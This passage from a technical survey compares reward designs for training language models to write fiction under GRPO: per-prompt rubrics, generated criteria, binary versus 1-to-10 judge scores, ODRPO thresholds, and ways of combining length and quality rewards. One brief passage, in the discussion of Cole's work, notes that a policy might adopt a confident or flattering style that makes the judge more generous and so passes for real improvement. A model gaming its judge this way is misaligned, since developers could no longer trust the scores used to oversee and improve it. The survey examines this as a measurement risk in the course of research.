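Judging each criterion in a separate call takes more compute. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics average 7.5 criteria and their groups have 16 responses, which makes 120 calls per prompt instead of 16. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, reduce the number of calls by choosing which criteria to check. They borrow a model from educational testing, in which exam questions differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong students from weak ones. They treat the pattern of passes and fails as evidence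 about one underlying quality instead of adding up points. On four test sets, most of them medical or scientific, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained this way scored 1.7 points higher on average than with ordinary GRPO. The method assumes that every criterion becomes easier to pass as that one quality rises. This may not hold for short fiction, where developing one quality can leave less space for another.

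### Writing a criterion that a judge can apply

Shen and colleagues give the model that writes their rubrics a list of rules. Each criterion should test one thing, so "identifies George Washington as the first president and mentions that he served two terms" becomes two criteria. Each should be specific to the prompt and avoid words like "good" that leave the standard for passing unclear. It should also contain the answer, as in "mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" rather than "mentions the capital of Canada". As a rule of thumb, a response should fail about half the criteria. This fits the arithmetic above, where a criterion that every story passes gives the model nothing to learn from.

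Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics written for each prompt with scoring every response on the same four points (correct, complete, concise and helpful). The model trained with the same four points for every prompt did worse.

These rules suit questions with factual answers. For fiction, a developer can't write the right ending into a criterion without writing part of the story, so the yes-or-no questions researchers use are looser. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) worked with eight creative writing experts to develop 14 such questions, which make up the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. One of them, as reprinted in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025), is whether the ending feels "natural and earned, as opposed to arbitrary or abrupt". That tests roughly one thing, but each reader has to decide what counts as earned.

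"The story is frightening" has the same problem in a worse form, since it doesn't tell the judge what to look for. A developer could replace it with four criteria:

- Before the halfway point, something in the setting changes without an ordinary explanation.
- The narrator could lose a person or thing that the story names.
- The narrator tries to escape the haunting or explain it away, and fails.
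- The last paragraph leaves the danger in place.

A judge can settle each of these by pointing to a passage. But the list describes only one kind of frightening story. A story whose narrator never notices that anything is wrong would fail the third criterion, though it might be more frightening for that reason. A dull story could pass all four. The replacements check for devices that often frighten readers, whereas the original criterion, though vague, was about the effect itself. They also barely cover timing and surprise. One compromise is to keep "a reader would find this story frightening" as a fifth criterion with a small weight, although the verdicts on it will be less consistent.

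### Generating rubrics

Writing rubrics by hand for thousands of prompts is slow, so developers usually have a language model do it. On health questions, model-written rubrics can work as well as human-written ones. Gunjal and colleagues' policy scored 34.8% after training on human-written rubrics and 35.9% after training on rubrics from a model that had seen a reference answer. It scored 32.0% when the model wrote the rubrics without reference answers. A ghost story has no reference answer of this kind, although a developer could show the model a good story written for the same prompt.

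A poorly made rubric can be worse than none. In February 2026, Shen and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o picks the better of two responses. They used JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of responses on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and PPE, which has about 10,000 human choices between chatbot answers. The table gives the percentage of pairs that GPT-4o judged correctly.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
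|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Written after seeing sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Split, filtered and reweighted | 73.3 | 73.7 |

A coin toss would get 50% of the pairs right. Part of the drop to 42.9% may come from ties, since the judge picks a response only if its total is higher, and two responses can easily pass the same generic criteria.

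The last row is the researchers' own method, which works as follows:

1. A model reads the prompt and eight sample responses and proposes a rubric, with 7.4 criteria on average for JudgeBench.
2. If more than two of the eight responses satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into two narrower ones.
3. The program discards criteria that favor responses from a weak model over those from a strong one, and criteria that repeat or contradict others.
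4. The splitting and filtering continue until the program has rejected 15 proposals. By then the JudgeBench rubrics have about 20 criteria.
5. The program sets the weights so that criteria that tend to pass or fail together don't dominate the total.

The reason for the last step is that overlapping criteria add little information. If *m* criteria are equally informative and each pair has correlation *ρ*, Shen and colleagues' bound on the judge's error depends on

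$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

which works as the number of independent criteria that the list is worth. At a correlation of 0.2, seven criteria are worth about 3.2 independent ones and twenty are worth about 4.2. No list, however long, is worth more than five.

The refined rubrics also worked better as a reward. Training with them on 4,000 everyday chatbot requests raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on a test of general assistant skills from 77.9 to 82.8. Training with the rubrics from the table's third row raised it to 79.2.

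The paper's examples show how splitting can go wrong for writing. For the request "Write me an essay about monkeys", the first rubric had seven sensible criteria, such as continuous prose and a focus on monkeys. The final rubric has 33, which cover seed dispersal, the wildlife trade, monkeys as tricksters in folklore and the ethics of research. Monkeys in art, music and dance appear twice, but no criterion requires an introduction or a conclusion. Another user wanted the shortest possible sales email, and the first rubric set a limit of 100 words. The final rubric has 30 criteria, including a case study, a metaphor or story, statistics and an outline of the service's steps. One criterion still concerns brevity, but an email that met most of the others would be long.

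Shen and colleagues acknowledge that splitting can produce criteria based on accidental features of the sample responses, and they rely on the repetition filter and the stopping rule to limit this. The splitting rule itself is a problem for fiction, because it would break up "the story is coherent" as too easy. Most competent stories are coherent, but a developer would still want to keep that requirement.

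In *Many Voices, One Reward* (July 2026), Fu, Yang and colleagues argue that a model writing a rubric as one generic evaluator overlooks whole aspects of quality. For a request to analyze every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange, the model wrote a rubric that rewards listing them all. Their method prompts the model in five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. In each role, the model writes three to seven yes-or-no criteria and weights them from 1 to 3. The combined rubric for the NASDAQ request rewards saying that the task is impractical and narrowing it.

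A 3-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 40.9% with one generic evaluator to 55.1% with five roles. Running the generic evaluator five times and pooling its criteria reached only 45.1%, so the longer list alone does not explain the gain. When used as a reward, the five-role rubrics raised a small model's score on the test of assistant skills from 57.8 to 63.7, while the generic evaluator's rubrics raised it to 62.0.

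Fu and colleagues delete only criteria with identical wording, because they take agreement between roles as a sign that a criterion matters, whereas Shen and colleagues reduce the weight of criteria that agree. Neither study tested fiction separately. Fu and colleagues name their fixed set of roles as a limitation, and for a ghost story an editor or a horror reader would probably contribute more than an AI researcher.

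### Whether literary quality has parts

Adding up criteria assumes that a story's quality is close to the sum of its parts, which many readers would deny. A story with a vague setting and hardly any plot can succeed because of its voice, but it would lose points for both under a rubric. The Consensual Assessment Technique, a method from creativity research, avoids criteria altogether and takes the collective judgment of experts as the most valid measure of a work. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) notes more mildly that yes-or-no answers to the Torrance questions might miss nuances of creative quality.

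Training results give the objection some support. Motwani and colleagues trained models for 200 steps, each on a single criterion for fiction, such as plot coherence or character development. Performance on the chosen criterion kept rising, but overall story quality, as judged by another model, peaked around step 100 and then fell.

Judges may also be unable to recognize the individual qualities they are asked to judge. *Art or Artifice?* found almost no correlation between experts' answers and those of three language models from 2023. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's ratings of human-written stories with people's ratings on 11 dimensions. The correlation exceeded 0.30 only for elaboration and was 0.01 for surprise, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

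Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that no single question has to be decisive. Ten experts applied their 14 questions to 48 stories. The experts agreed only moderately on individual questions (0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance), but their total scores correlated at 0.69. Stories by professionals passed 84.7% of the questions on average and those by the 2023 models between 9% and 30%, so a good story can fail a few questions and still score higher. This is a fair defense of adding up verdicts, but the professional stories came from the *New Yorker*, and almost any sensible measure would have separated them from a 2023 chatbot's. A reward has to rank several stories by the same model, which differ much less from one another.

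A more cautious response is to keep only the questions that can be judged reliably. *CreativityPrism* (2025) uses the Torrance questions on which experts reached at least moderate agreement and on which its judge passed a check against human annotators. The remaining verdicts are more trustworthy, but the rubric no longer covers the qualities that experts disagree about.

Motwani and colleagues keep the criteria but have the judge compare two stories and pick the one that does better on a criterion. A story's reward is the share of the others in its group that it beats. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, with half the total weight on the newest. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories from the trained and untrained models, and they preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time.

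The comparisons seem to account for most of that improvement. When GPT-5.2 chose between stories, it preferred the full method's to the untrained model's 73.9% of the time. Comparisons on a fixed rubric reached 69.6%, while scoring each story on its own reached 57.5% with a fixed rubric and 55.7% with criteria added in stages. On health questions, comparisons added little when criteria were added in stages (a gain of 14.6% with comparisons and 13.4% without). Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the criteria. A judge can check whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, but whether a story has a clear plot is a matter of opinion. It is easier to decide which of two stories has the clearer plot.

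## Binary verdicts compared with graded scores

Binary verdicts often give GRPO nothing to learn from. Graded scores, such as ratings from 1 to 10, have this problem less often, but a one-point difference may be due to chance, and GRPO can turn it into a large advantage.

### Groups with no signal

Suppose the judge gives each ghost story a single pass or fail, and the policy's stories for a given prompt pass with probability *p*. The chance that all *G* stories in a group get the same verdict is

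$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

and in every such group all the advantages are zero. The table gives the percentage of groups this affects.

| Pass rate | 4 stories | 8 stories | 16 stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96 | 92 | 85 |
| 10% | 66 | 43 | 19 |
| 30% | 25 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 13 | 0.8 | under 0.1 |

A group is wasted when all its stories get the same verdict, which happens as often at a 90% pass rate as at 10%. A single binary verdict is therefore most useful when the policy passes about half the time, and it becomes less useful as the policy improves beyond that. Larger groups help, but each extra story takes time to write and judge.

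The average pass rate over all prompts can hide a lack of signal within groups. If the policy always passes on half the prompts and always fails on the other half, its average is 50%, but no group gives any signal.

When the verdicts differ, the rarer one gets the advantage that is larger in size. One pass in a group of eight gets +2.65, while each of the seven fails gets −0.38. With four passes and four fails, the advantages are +1 and −1. Strongly reinforcing a rare success is useful if the verdict is right, but a bad story that passed by mistake would also get +2.65.

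Groups in which every text gets the same total are less common when there are several criteria. If each criterion has a 10% pass rate and the verdicts are independent, the chance that eight stories all get the same total is 43% with one criterion and about 3% with four. Real verdicts vary less than in this example. In Yazdani and colleagues' experiments, mostly on medical and scientific prompts, between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every text in a group.

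Two texts can also get the same total by passing different criteria. With the earlier weights of 3 for the first-person narrator, 3 for the haunting, 1 for the setting and 2 for the ending, a story that passes only on its narrator gets the same reward as one that passes only on its setting and ending. Yazdani and colleagues' method can break some of these ties by accounting for how hard each criterion is to pass. Among pairs of texts that had passed the same number of criteria, it separated 83% on one medical dataset and 39% on a scientific one.

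Another remedy is to discard unanimous groups, as a variant of GRPO called DAPO does. *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a model that generates images. The model scored 83.3 out of 100 on a test of whether images match their descriptions, compared with 83.5 for ordinary GRPO. *RubricRL* judged each image on ten yes-or-no criteria, so probably few groups were unanimous. Generating 16 images and training on four of them, some chosen for high rewards and the rest at random, raised the score to 84.7.

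### Small differences that count as large ones

A continuous reward almost always separates the texts in a group, even when they hardly differ. The clipped linear length reward, which subtracts the relative error from 1, shows this clearly. Here are two groups of four stories with a target of 400 words:

| Lengths | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 200, 300, 400, 500 | 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75 | −1.41, 0, +1.41, 0 |
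| 396, 398, 400, 402 | 0.99, 0.995, 1, 0.995 | −1.41, 0, +1.41, 0 |

The advantages are identical because each reward in the second row is 0.98 plus 0.02 times the reward above it. Subtracting the group's mean removes the 0.98, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the 0.02. If length is the only reward, the update penalizes a story that is four words short as much as one that is 200 words short. A policy that has already learned to hit the target would keep changing its stories because of length differences that no reader would notice.

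A tolerance band of 360 to 440 words fixes this, because all four stories in the second group then get the full reward, so their advantages are all zero. The first group still gives a clear signal. Its advantages are −1.62, −0.02, +0.93 and +0.71 under the band formula from *LongWriter-Zero* with a maximum of 2,000 words.

The band doesn't help at its edge, though. In a group with 438, 440, 442 and 444 words, the longest story loses less than 0.003 of reward but gets an advantage of −1.51. A developer could instead leave out the division by the standard deviation. The highest advantage would then be 0.25 in the first group of the table and 0.005 in the second, in proportion to the differences in reward. But the strength of the updates would depend on the scale of the reward.

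If a judge gives seven stories a 7 and one an 8, the 8 has an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single pass among seven fails. This is reasonable if the eighth story is better, but if the judge would have given it a 7 on a second reading, the update reinforces a random difference.

### How steady a 1-to-10 score is

In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) measured how much a judge's scores vary when it scores the same text repeatedly. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a broad collection of chatbot requests. A 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-30B, then scored each response 16 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

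They summarized the agreement for each prompt with Kendall's W, a measure of how well several rankings of the same items agree. Each round of scoring gives one ranking of the responses. For *N* rounds and *M* responses,

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{N^2(M^3 - M)}$$

where *S* measures how far apart the responses' rank totals are (it is the sum of their squared distances from the average total). If all 16 rounds put the eight responses in the same order, the totals run from 16 for the best to 128 for the worst, and W is 1. If the rounds have nothing in common, every total is close to 72 and W is close to 0.

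The median W over the 1,000 prompts was 0.614, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.59 between two rounds. Scoring the same eight responses again would therefore often change their order. Patel and colleagues suggest that stable training needs a W of at least 0.9, but they didn't test this by training with judges at different levels of agreement.

The judge sometimes gave the same response very different scores. The standard deviation of a response's 16 scores reached about 4.5, close to the largest possible on this scale, so that response must have received a mixture of very low and very high scores. The judge's instructions may be partly responsible. They list five requirements, such as accuracy and obeying the user's constraints, and a response that violates any of them must get a 1, which builds a binary verdict into the 1-to-10 score. If the judge detects a violation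 on one reading and misses it on the next, the score jumps from 1 to something high.

The low agreement has other possible causes. The judge had to score each response without reasoning about it first, and Patel and colleagues expect judges that reason to be more reliable. The eight responses also came from the same model, and if they were about equally good, even small scoring errors would change their order. The same problem arises in GRPO, which also compares responses from one model.

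Verdicts on narrow criteria can be much more consistent. Yazdani and colleagues collected three verdicts on each combination of response and criterion, and on average only 1.27% of the verdicts differed from the majority. This doesn't prove that binary judging is more consistent in general. Their judge, GPT-5.5, was a stronger model, and a criterion about a medical fact leaves less room for doubt than the overall quality of a chatbot's answer. A judge can also repeat the same mistake, so consistent verdicts aren't necessarily correct.

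### Splitting a score into thresholds

One wrong score changes the advantage of every text in its group. Suppose eight stories should score 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9, but the judge wrongly finds a violation in the best one and gives it a 1. The error lowers the group's mean and raises its standard deviation. The advantage of the two stories with a 7 rises from zero to a positive value, and that of the story with a 5 rises from −1.63 to −0.47.

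Patel and colleagues' method, Ordinal Decomposition for Robust Policy Optimization (ODRPO), replaces each score with a series of yes-or-no questions. Is the score at least 2? Is it at least 3? The questions continue up to 10. A story with a score of 7 passes the questions up to 7 and fails those for 8, 9 and 10. The program calculates a separate advantage for each threshold and adds them up:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_i^{(k)} - m_k}{s_k}$$

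Here *r*ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is 1 if story *i* scored at least *k* and 0 otherwise, *m*ₖ and *s*ₖ are the mean and standard deviation of these values in the group, and *w*ₖ is a weight. A threshold contributes nothing if all the stories pass it or all fail it. The table shows the effect of the mistaken 1, with all weights set to 1.

| Deserved score | GRPO, no error | GRPO, with error | ODRPO, no error | ODRPO, with error |
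|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.63 | −0.47 | −5.09 | −1.80 |
| 6 (two stories) | −0.82 | 0 | −2.07 | +0.51 |
| 7 (two stories) | 0 | +0.47 | 0 | +2.51 |
| 8 (two stories) | +0.82 | +0.94 | +2.07 | +4.82 |
| 9, misjudged as 1 | +1.63 | −2.36 | +5.09 | −13.89 |

ODRPO rescales its advantages across the whole training batch afterwards, so their sizes aren't comparable with GRPO's, and the gaps between stories matter instead. The error shrinks the gap between the story with a 5 and those with an 8 by 42% under GRPO, but by less than 8% under ODRPO. ODRPO preserves most of the differences between the other seven stories, but it still heavily penalizes the misjudged story for a fault it doesn't have.

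The weights can reduce that penalty. Patel and colleagues' basic scheme gives the most weight to thresholds that about half the group passes, and somewhat more to high thresholds than to low ones. A second scheme also lowers the weight of thresholds below the group's median score. In the example, only the misjudged story fails thresholds 2 to 5, and the second scheme cuts the penalty from those thresholds by more than half compared with the basic scheme.

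They trained two models for one pass through the UltraFeedback prompts, once with GRPO and once with MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. Each cell of the table gives the score without ODRPO, then the score with ODRPO under the second weighting scheme. The three tests measure how well the model answers from a supplied document, how often a judge prefers the trained model to the untrained one on general requests, and how well the model follows instructions that a program can check.

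| Model and algorithm | Document-based answers | Preferred on general requests | Checkable instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 19.0 → 20.0 | 56.9 → 58.1 | 64.8 → 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MaxRL | 14.2 → 16.3 | 53.2 → 57.2 | 66.1 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 12.2 → 13.0 | 55.3 → 56.4 | 65.2 → 65.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, MaxRL | 11.7 → 13.3 | 55.3 → 56.0 | 64.3 → 66.4 |

Most scores rose, usually by one or two points. The paper's headline gains of 14.8% and 7.5% are relative increases, equal to 2.1 and 4.0 points in the second row. In the same row, the score for following instructions fell by 1.7 points. The paper gives no error ranges, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The method adds no measurable training time, which makes even a small improvement attractive. None of the three tests focuses on fiction.

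It is less clear that the improvement comes from handling noise. The direct way to reduce noise is to score each text many times and use the most common score. With Qwen2.5-7B and MaxRL, using 16 scores per text raised the preference rate from 53.2% to 54.6%, while ODRPO reached 57.2% with a single score. If noise were the whole problem, 16 scores should have brought the rate closer to ODRPO's. Although the most common score is a fairly crude summary of the 16, some of ODRPO's benefit probably comes from something else, such as how it spreads the advantages.

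The weighting schemes don't clearly help either. With GRPO and the same model, equal weights gave a higher preference rate (59.3%) than both schemes but did worse on document-based answers.

Patel and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for binary thresholds. With binary rewards and large groups, GRPO's updates increase a single function of the pass rate *p*, (2/π) arcsin √*p*. With three or more grades, they prove that no such function exists in general, so the updates need not increase any fixed objective. Summing binary thresholds restores a fixed objective, but the rescaling across the batch and the second weighting scheme each remove it, so the theory can't explain the results in the table.

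### Whether to keep a middle grade

Many rubrics let the judge mark a criterion as partly met. An ending to the ghost story, for example, might mention an object from the opening without depending on it. A developer can score this as 0.5 or count it as a pass or a fail.

*Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from the AI company StepFun, argues for removing the middle grade from a three-grade scale. StepFun trained a 32-billion-parameter model to search the web and write research reports. At first the judge marked each criterion "fully satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied", worth 1, 0.5 and 0. StepFun found that strong models agreed less with one another, and with human experts, on "partially satisfied" than on the other grades, so it made every judgment binary. A desirable quality now counts only if it is fully present, while a fault counts even if it is only partly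 present.

This removes some disagreements between judges but widens others. For a desirable quality, the gap between "partially" and "not" falls from 0.5 to 0, while the gap between "partially" and "fully" grows from 0.5 to 1. The change therefore reduces noise only if enough of the disagreement is between "partially" and "not". StepFun says the binary version makes the signal clearer and speeds up training, but it doesn't report how often each kind of disagreement occurs, and its account of the reward doesn't compare training with and without the middle grade.

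Binary verdicts are also less of a drawback in this project than they would be for a short story. The judge checks each report against many criteria, so the total can still take many values. StepFun also trained with PPO, which uses a second network to predict the reward. The policy can learn from a prompt even if all the reports written for it get the same total, because that total can still differ from the prediction.

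Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, takes the opposite view and recommends at least three grades. Cole treats a binary verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score with a cutoff. Suppose the judge's hidden score for an ending runs from 0 to 10, the ending passes at 6, and four stories have endings at 4, 5, 7 and 8. The verdicts stay the same if training moves each score halfway to the cutoff, to 5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7, or twice as far from it, to 2, 4, 8 and 10. In either case, the developer can't tell from the verdicts that the stories have changed.

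A second cutoff reveals many of these changes. If "partially met" starts at 4.5, the story that moved from 4 to 5 goes from a fail to a partial pass. Stretching the scores around a fixed 6 moves all the others, including those near 4.5, so it can change some verdicts too.

To prove that a second cutoff is enough, Cole assumes that the hidden scores follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with two unknowns, the mean and the standard deviation. The table compares two imaginary policies, with a pass at 6 and a partial pass at 4.

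| Hidden scores for endings | Pass | At least partial |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 5, standard deviation 1 | 16% | 84% |
| Mean 4, standard deviation 2 | 16% | 50% |

We can't distinguish the two policies by pass rate alone, even though the second one's endings are worse on average and much more uneven. The two percentages together determine both unknowns. Adding more binary criteria doesn't help, because each new criterion has a hidden scale that can stretch in the same way.

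If the scores don't follow a bell curve, three grades still give more information than two, but the proof no longer holds. Scores can move between two cutoffs without changing the grade. For example, the scores of all partly successful endings could rise from just above 4 to just below 6, and the judge would still report the same number of partial passes.

Even continuous scores can't distinguish one kind of change from real improvement. Cole models each hidden score as a shared quality, multiplied by the criterion's sensitivity to it, plus independent variation. Anything that raises all the scores in proportion to those sensitivities therefore looks like real improvement. A more confident or flattering style might have this effect if it made the judge more generous on every criterion. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the judge, such as human readers or an independent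 judge.

Cole tested the argument on a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on mathematics and science problems, with a judge using seven criteria. He took a statistical model of the judge's scores and stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. By construction, none of the 14 stretches (seven criteria on two sets of problems) changed the binary verdicts. With three grades, each stretch shifted between 2% and 11% of the outcomes. With 1,024 answers, a statistical test given both distributions detected the change at least 96.5% of the time. In a separate constructed example, two policies differed by 18 percentage points in predicted accuracy but had identical three-grade results on all seven criteria.

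These tests show that such changes are possible, but not that training often causes them. Cole looked in ordinary training for a policy change that the verdicts missed completely and found none. The model of a shared quality fitted the mathematics and science results only roughly, and on HealthBench, a set of open-ended health questions, its predictions were worse than assuming no change. Cole suggests that the health tasks were so varied that the criteria moved separately. Fiction may well have the same problem, since the qualities of a short story compete for space.

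StepFun mainly wants a reward that different judges would agree on, while Cole mainly wants records that show how the policy's outputs have changed. Neither compared the writing of policies trained on two grades with that of policies trained on three. A developer could have the judge grade on a three-point scale, convert the grades to binary for training and keep the originals for monitoring. Random disagreement about the middle grade matters less in monitoring, because the developer looks at averages over thousands of verdicts.

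This works only if "partially met" always means the same thing, so the rubric should define it. For the ghost story's ending, it could mean that an earlier detail returns but the ending would make sense without it.

### Comparisons in training

The main comparisons of binary and graded scores on text change more than the scale, so they don't isolate the effect of the number of grades. A clean test would keep the judge, the criteria and the starting model the same.

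The study closest to creative writing is *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* by Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write Chinese greetings, such as wishes for the New Year or for a friend who has bought a car. One reward came from a judge that labelled each greeting good (1) or bad (0), and the other from a reward model that gave a continuous score.

The researchers trained the reward model on 7,896 pairs of better and worse greetings, which came from the decisions of several language model agents that debated the greetings' strengths and weaknesses. For the judge, one model wrote bad greetings that were hard to recognize while another tried to detect them. The researchers revised the detector's instructions using its mistakes and labeled examples.

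The researchers used GRPO with each reward, starting either from the original model or from a version they had first fine-tuned on examples. Trained evaluators, all native Chinese speakers, then rated the greetings. The table gives the percentage they found acceptable, first for common occasions such as the New Year and then for less common ones.

| Training | Common occasions | Other occasions |
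|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 90.0 | 86.2 |
| Binary judge | 95.0 | 92.4 |
| Reward model | did not converge | did not converge |
| Fine-tuning, then binary judge | 93.0 | 90.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then reward model | 94.6 | 91.2 |

The binary judge produced the best model, and Wei and colleagues conclude that discrete rewards can work very well. But it beat the best reward-model run by only 0.4 points on common occasions and 1.2 on the others, and the two runs started from different models. When both methods started from the same fine-tuned model, the reward model did slightly better. The judge's clearest advantage was that it could train the original model at all, but that could be due to the judge's instructions or the quality of the reward model rather than the number of possible grades.

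Unanimous verdicts may explain why fine-tuning first didn't help training with the judge, because a group of eight greetings gives no training signal when all eight pass or all eight fail. The judge passed about 56% of the original model's greetings for common occasions, and 92.6% after fine-tuning. If every prompt had the same pass rate, about 1% of groups would have been unanimous before fine-tuning and about 54% after. A reward model would still give the greetings in those groups different scores.

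The evaluators also rated five qualities from 1 to 3, and these ratings separate the models more clearly than the share of acceptable greetings does. With Wei and colleagues' weights, the model trained with the judge alone averaged 2.57, compared with 2.42 for fine-tuning followed by the reward model. The difference in creativity was larger, at 2.65 compared with 2.42. A greeting counted as acceptable if its weighted score was at least 2, so the binary measure did not capture most of the improvement above that score. Greetings are very short, so the results may not carry over to stories, where a single verdict has to cover much more.

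Gunjal and colleagues compared three kinds of reward on medical questions. In the first version of their paper, from July 2025, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each kind and tested it on 1,000 questions from HealthBench. Two different models wrote the rubrics. The table gives the scores out of 100.

| Reward | Rubrics by o3-mini | Rubrics by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no for each criterion, added up | 25.6 | 29.8 |
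| 1 to 10, judge sees the rubric | 31.1 | 31.9 |
| 1 to 10, no rubric | 24.9 | 24.9 |

The two graded rows use the same 1-to-10 scale, so the gain of 6 to 7 points between them comes from showing the judge the rubric. Without the rubric, the model trained on graded scores did little better than the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model, which scored 23.6.

The two rows with rubrics are harder to compare, because they also differ in whether the judge read the whole rubric at once. The graded score did better by 5.5 points with o3-mini's rubrics and by 2.1 with GPT-4o's. Using GPT-4o's rubrics instead of o3-mini's raised the yes-or-no result by 4.2 points, about as much as changing the type of reward. It raised the graded result by only 0.8, which suggests that a judge that sees the whole rubric can partly make up for the rubric's weaknesses.

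On science questions, graded scores with a rubric again did better than added-up verdicts, but those results varied by up to five points between repeated tests. The questions were also multiple-choice, so the results are weak evidence about writing. In the version published at ICLR 2026, Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains over scoring without a rubric of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on the science questions. In the first version, those figures were 28% and 13%.

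In image generation, averaged yes-or-no verdicts did better than several continuous rewards. Feng and colleagues' ten binary criteria led to a score of 84.7 on the test of how well images match their descriptions, while the best of six other rewards reached 80.9 with the same starting model. The alternatives included a measure of similarity between image and text and models trained on human preferences, so the experiment compares whole scoring systems and doesn't isolate the effect of binary scoring. The judge's verdicts matched people's in 94.8% of the cases checked, but many of the criteria concern visible facts, such as the number of zebras in a picture. A judge is unlikely to be as reliable on whether a story's ending feels earned.

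## Combining length and judged quality in one reward

GRPO needs one advantage for each story, but a length reward and a judge produce two numbers. The rule for combining them determines, for example, whether a good ghost story of half the requested length ranks above a bad one of exactly the right length.

Write *q* for the judged quality and *ℓ* for the length reward. Developers have four main options:

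- A weighted sum, *q* + *wℓ*, which the program computes before the advantages.
- A product, *q* × *ℓ*, or a gate that adds the length reward only for texts that pass on quality.
- Separate normalization, which computes one set of advantages from *q* and another from *ℓ* and averages them.
- Weights that change during training or from group to group.

### One group under four rules

Suppose the policy answers the 400-word request with four stories, and the judge gives each a single pass or fail. The length reward is 1 minus the relative error in length. Each of the last four columns shows the stories' advantages under a different rule.

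| Story | Words | Quality | Length | Sum first | Multiply | Gate | Normalize first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.51 | +0.40 | +0.75 | −0.11 |
| B | 400 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.51 | −0.93 | −0.99 | +0.11 |
| C | 360 | 1 | 0.9 | +1.32 | +1.46 | +1.22 | +0.86 |
| D | 240 | 0 | 0.6 | −1.32 | −0.93 | −0.99 | −0.86 |

Story C scores highest under every rule, but the scores of A and B depend on the rule. With a plain sum, A, the good half-length story, beats B by 1.5 to 1.0, and it stays ahead for any length weight below 2. Under multiplication or the gate, B gets no credit for its perfect length, so it ties with D.

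Normalizing quality and length separately reverses the order of A and B. The quality advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1, and the length advantages are −1.21, +1.21, +0.73 and −0.73. Averaging them gives A a slightly negative advantage and B a slightly positive one, so the update makes the good story, A, less likely and the bad story, B, more likely.

### What "equal" weights mean

Normalizing quality and length separately changes their relative weight, even though each supplies half of the average, because each reward is divided by its own standard deviation. In this group the standard deviation is 0.5 for quality and 0.206 for length, so the normalized average ranks the stories as a sum of the raw rewards would if length counted 2.4 times as much as quality.

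This hidden weight grows as the policy gets better at controlling length. Suppose four later stories get the same verdicts but have 380, 400, 396 and 384 words. Their length rewards are 0.95, 1, 0.99 and 0.96, only a tenth as far apart as before. Normalization stretches these rewards back to the same four values, so the advantages are again −0.11, +0.11, +0.86 and −0.86. The good 380-word story gets a lower advantage than the bad 400-word one because it is 20 words short, and a point of length reward counts about 24 times as much as a point of quality reward. Summing the rewards before normalizing would give these two stories +0.96 and −0.96.

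A tolerance band of 360 to 440 words again solves this, because the rewards of the four later stories then differ only by quality. The developer can also give normalized quality more weight. In this example, the good story ranks first again if the weight on quality is more than 1.21 times the weight on length.

Summing rewards before normalizing them also gives them hidden weights. *Two is better than one* (2026) points out that the reward with the larger spread dominates the sum, and that normalizing each reward first lets the developer's chosen weights control the mix. In its experiments on a small model, accuracy stayed at its peak with separate normalization but drifted down when the rewards were summed first. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that separate normalization still weights the rewards implicitly.

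Both are right because they measure weight in different units. Summing gives equal weight to one point of each reward, while normalization gives equal weight to one standard deviation of each. For judge verdicts and length rewards that both run from 0 to 1, points seem the better unit, since their value doesn't depend on which other stories the policy wrote. But a trained reward model's scores have an arbitrary scale, so the developer has to rescale them. One alternative to normalization is to divide by a fixed number, as Rajendhran and colleagues do with their judge's scores.

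### GDPO: normalizing each reward separately

In *GDPO* (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) present normalizing each reward separately as a general replacement for GRPO when there are several rewards. After adding up the normalized rewards, the method rescales the totals across the whole training batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. This rescaling doesn't change the order of responses within each group.

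The main argument for GDPO is that summing rewards before normalizing them loses information. Suppose two stories are each scored on two pass/fail rewards, and the first passes both while the second passes neither. GRPO gives the same advantages as if the first story had passed only one, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. GDPO makes the advantages twice as large when the first story passes both as when it passes only one.

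Another example from Liu and colleagues doesn't work. Three texts get 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so their totals are equal and GRPO gives every text an advantage of zero. They say GDPO would give nonzero advantages here. It does for each reward separately, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel when added with equal weights.

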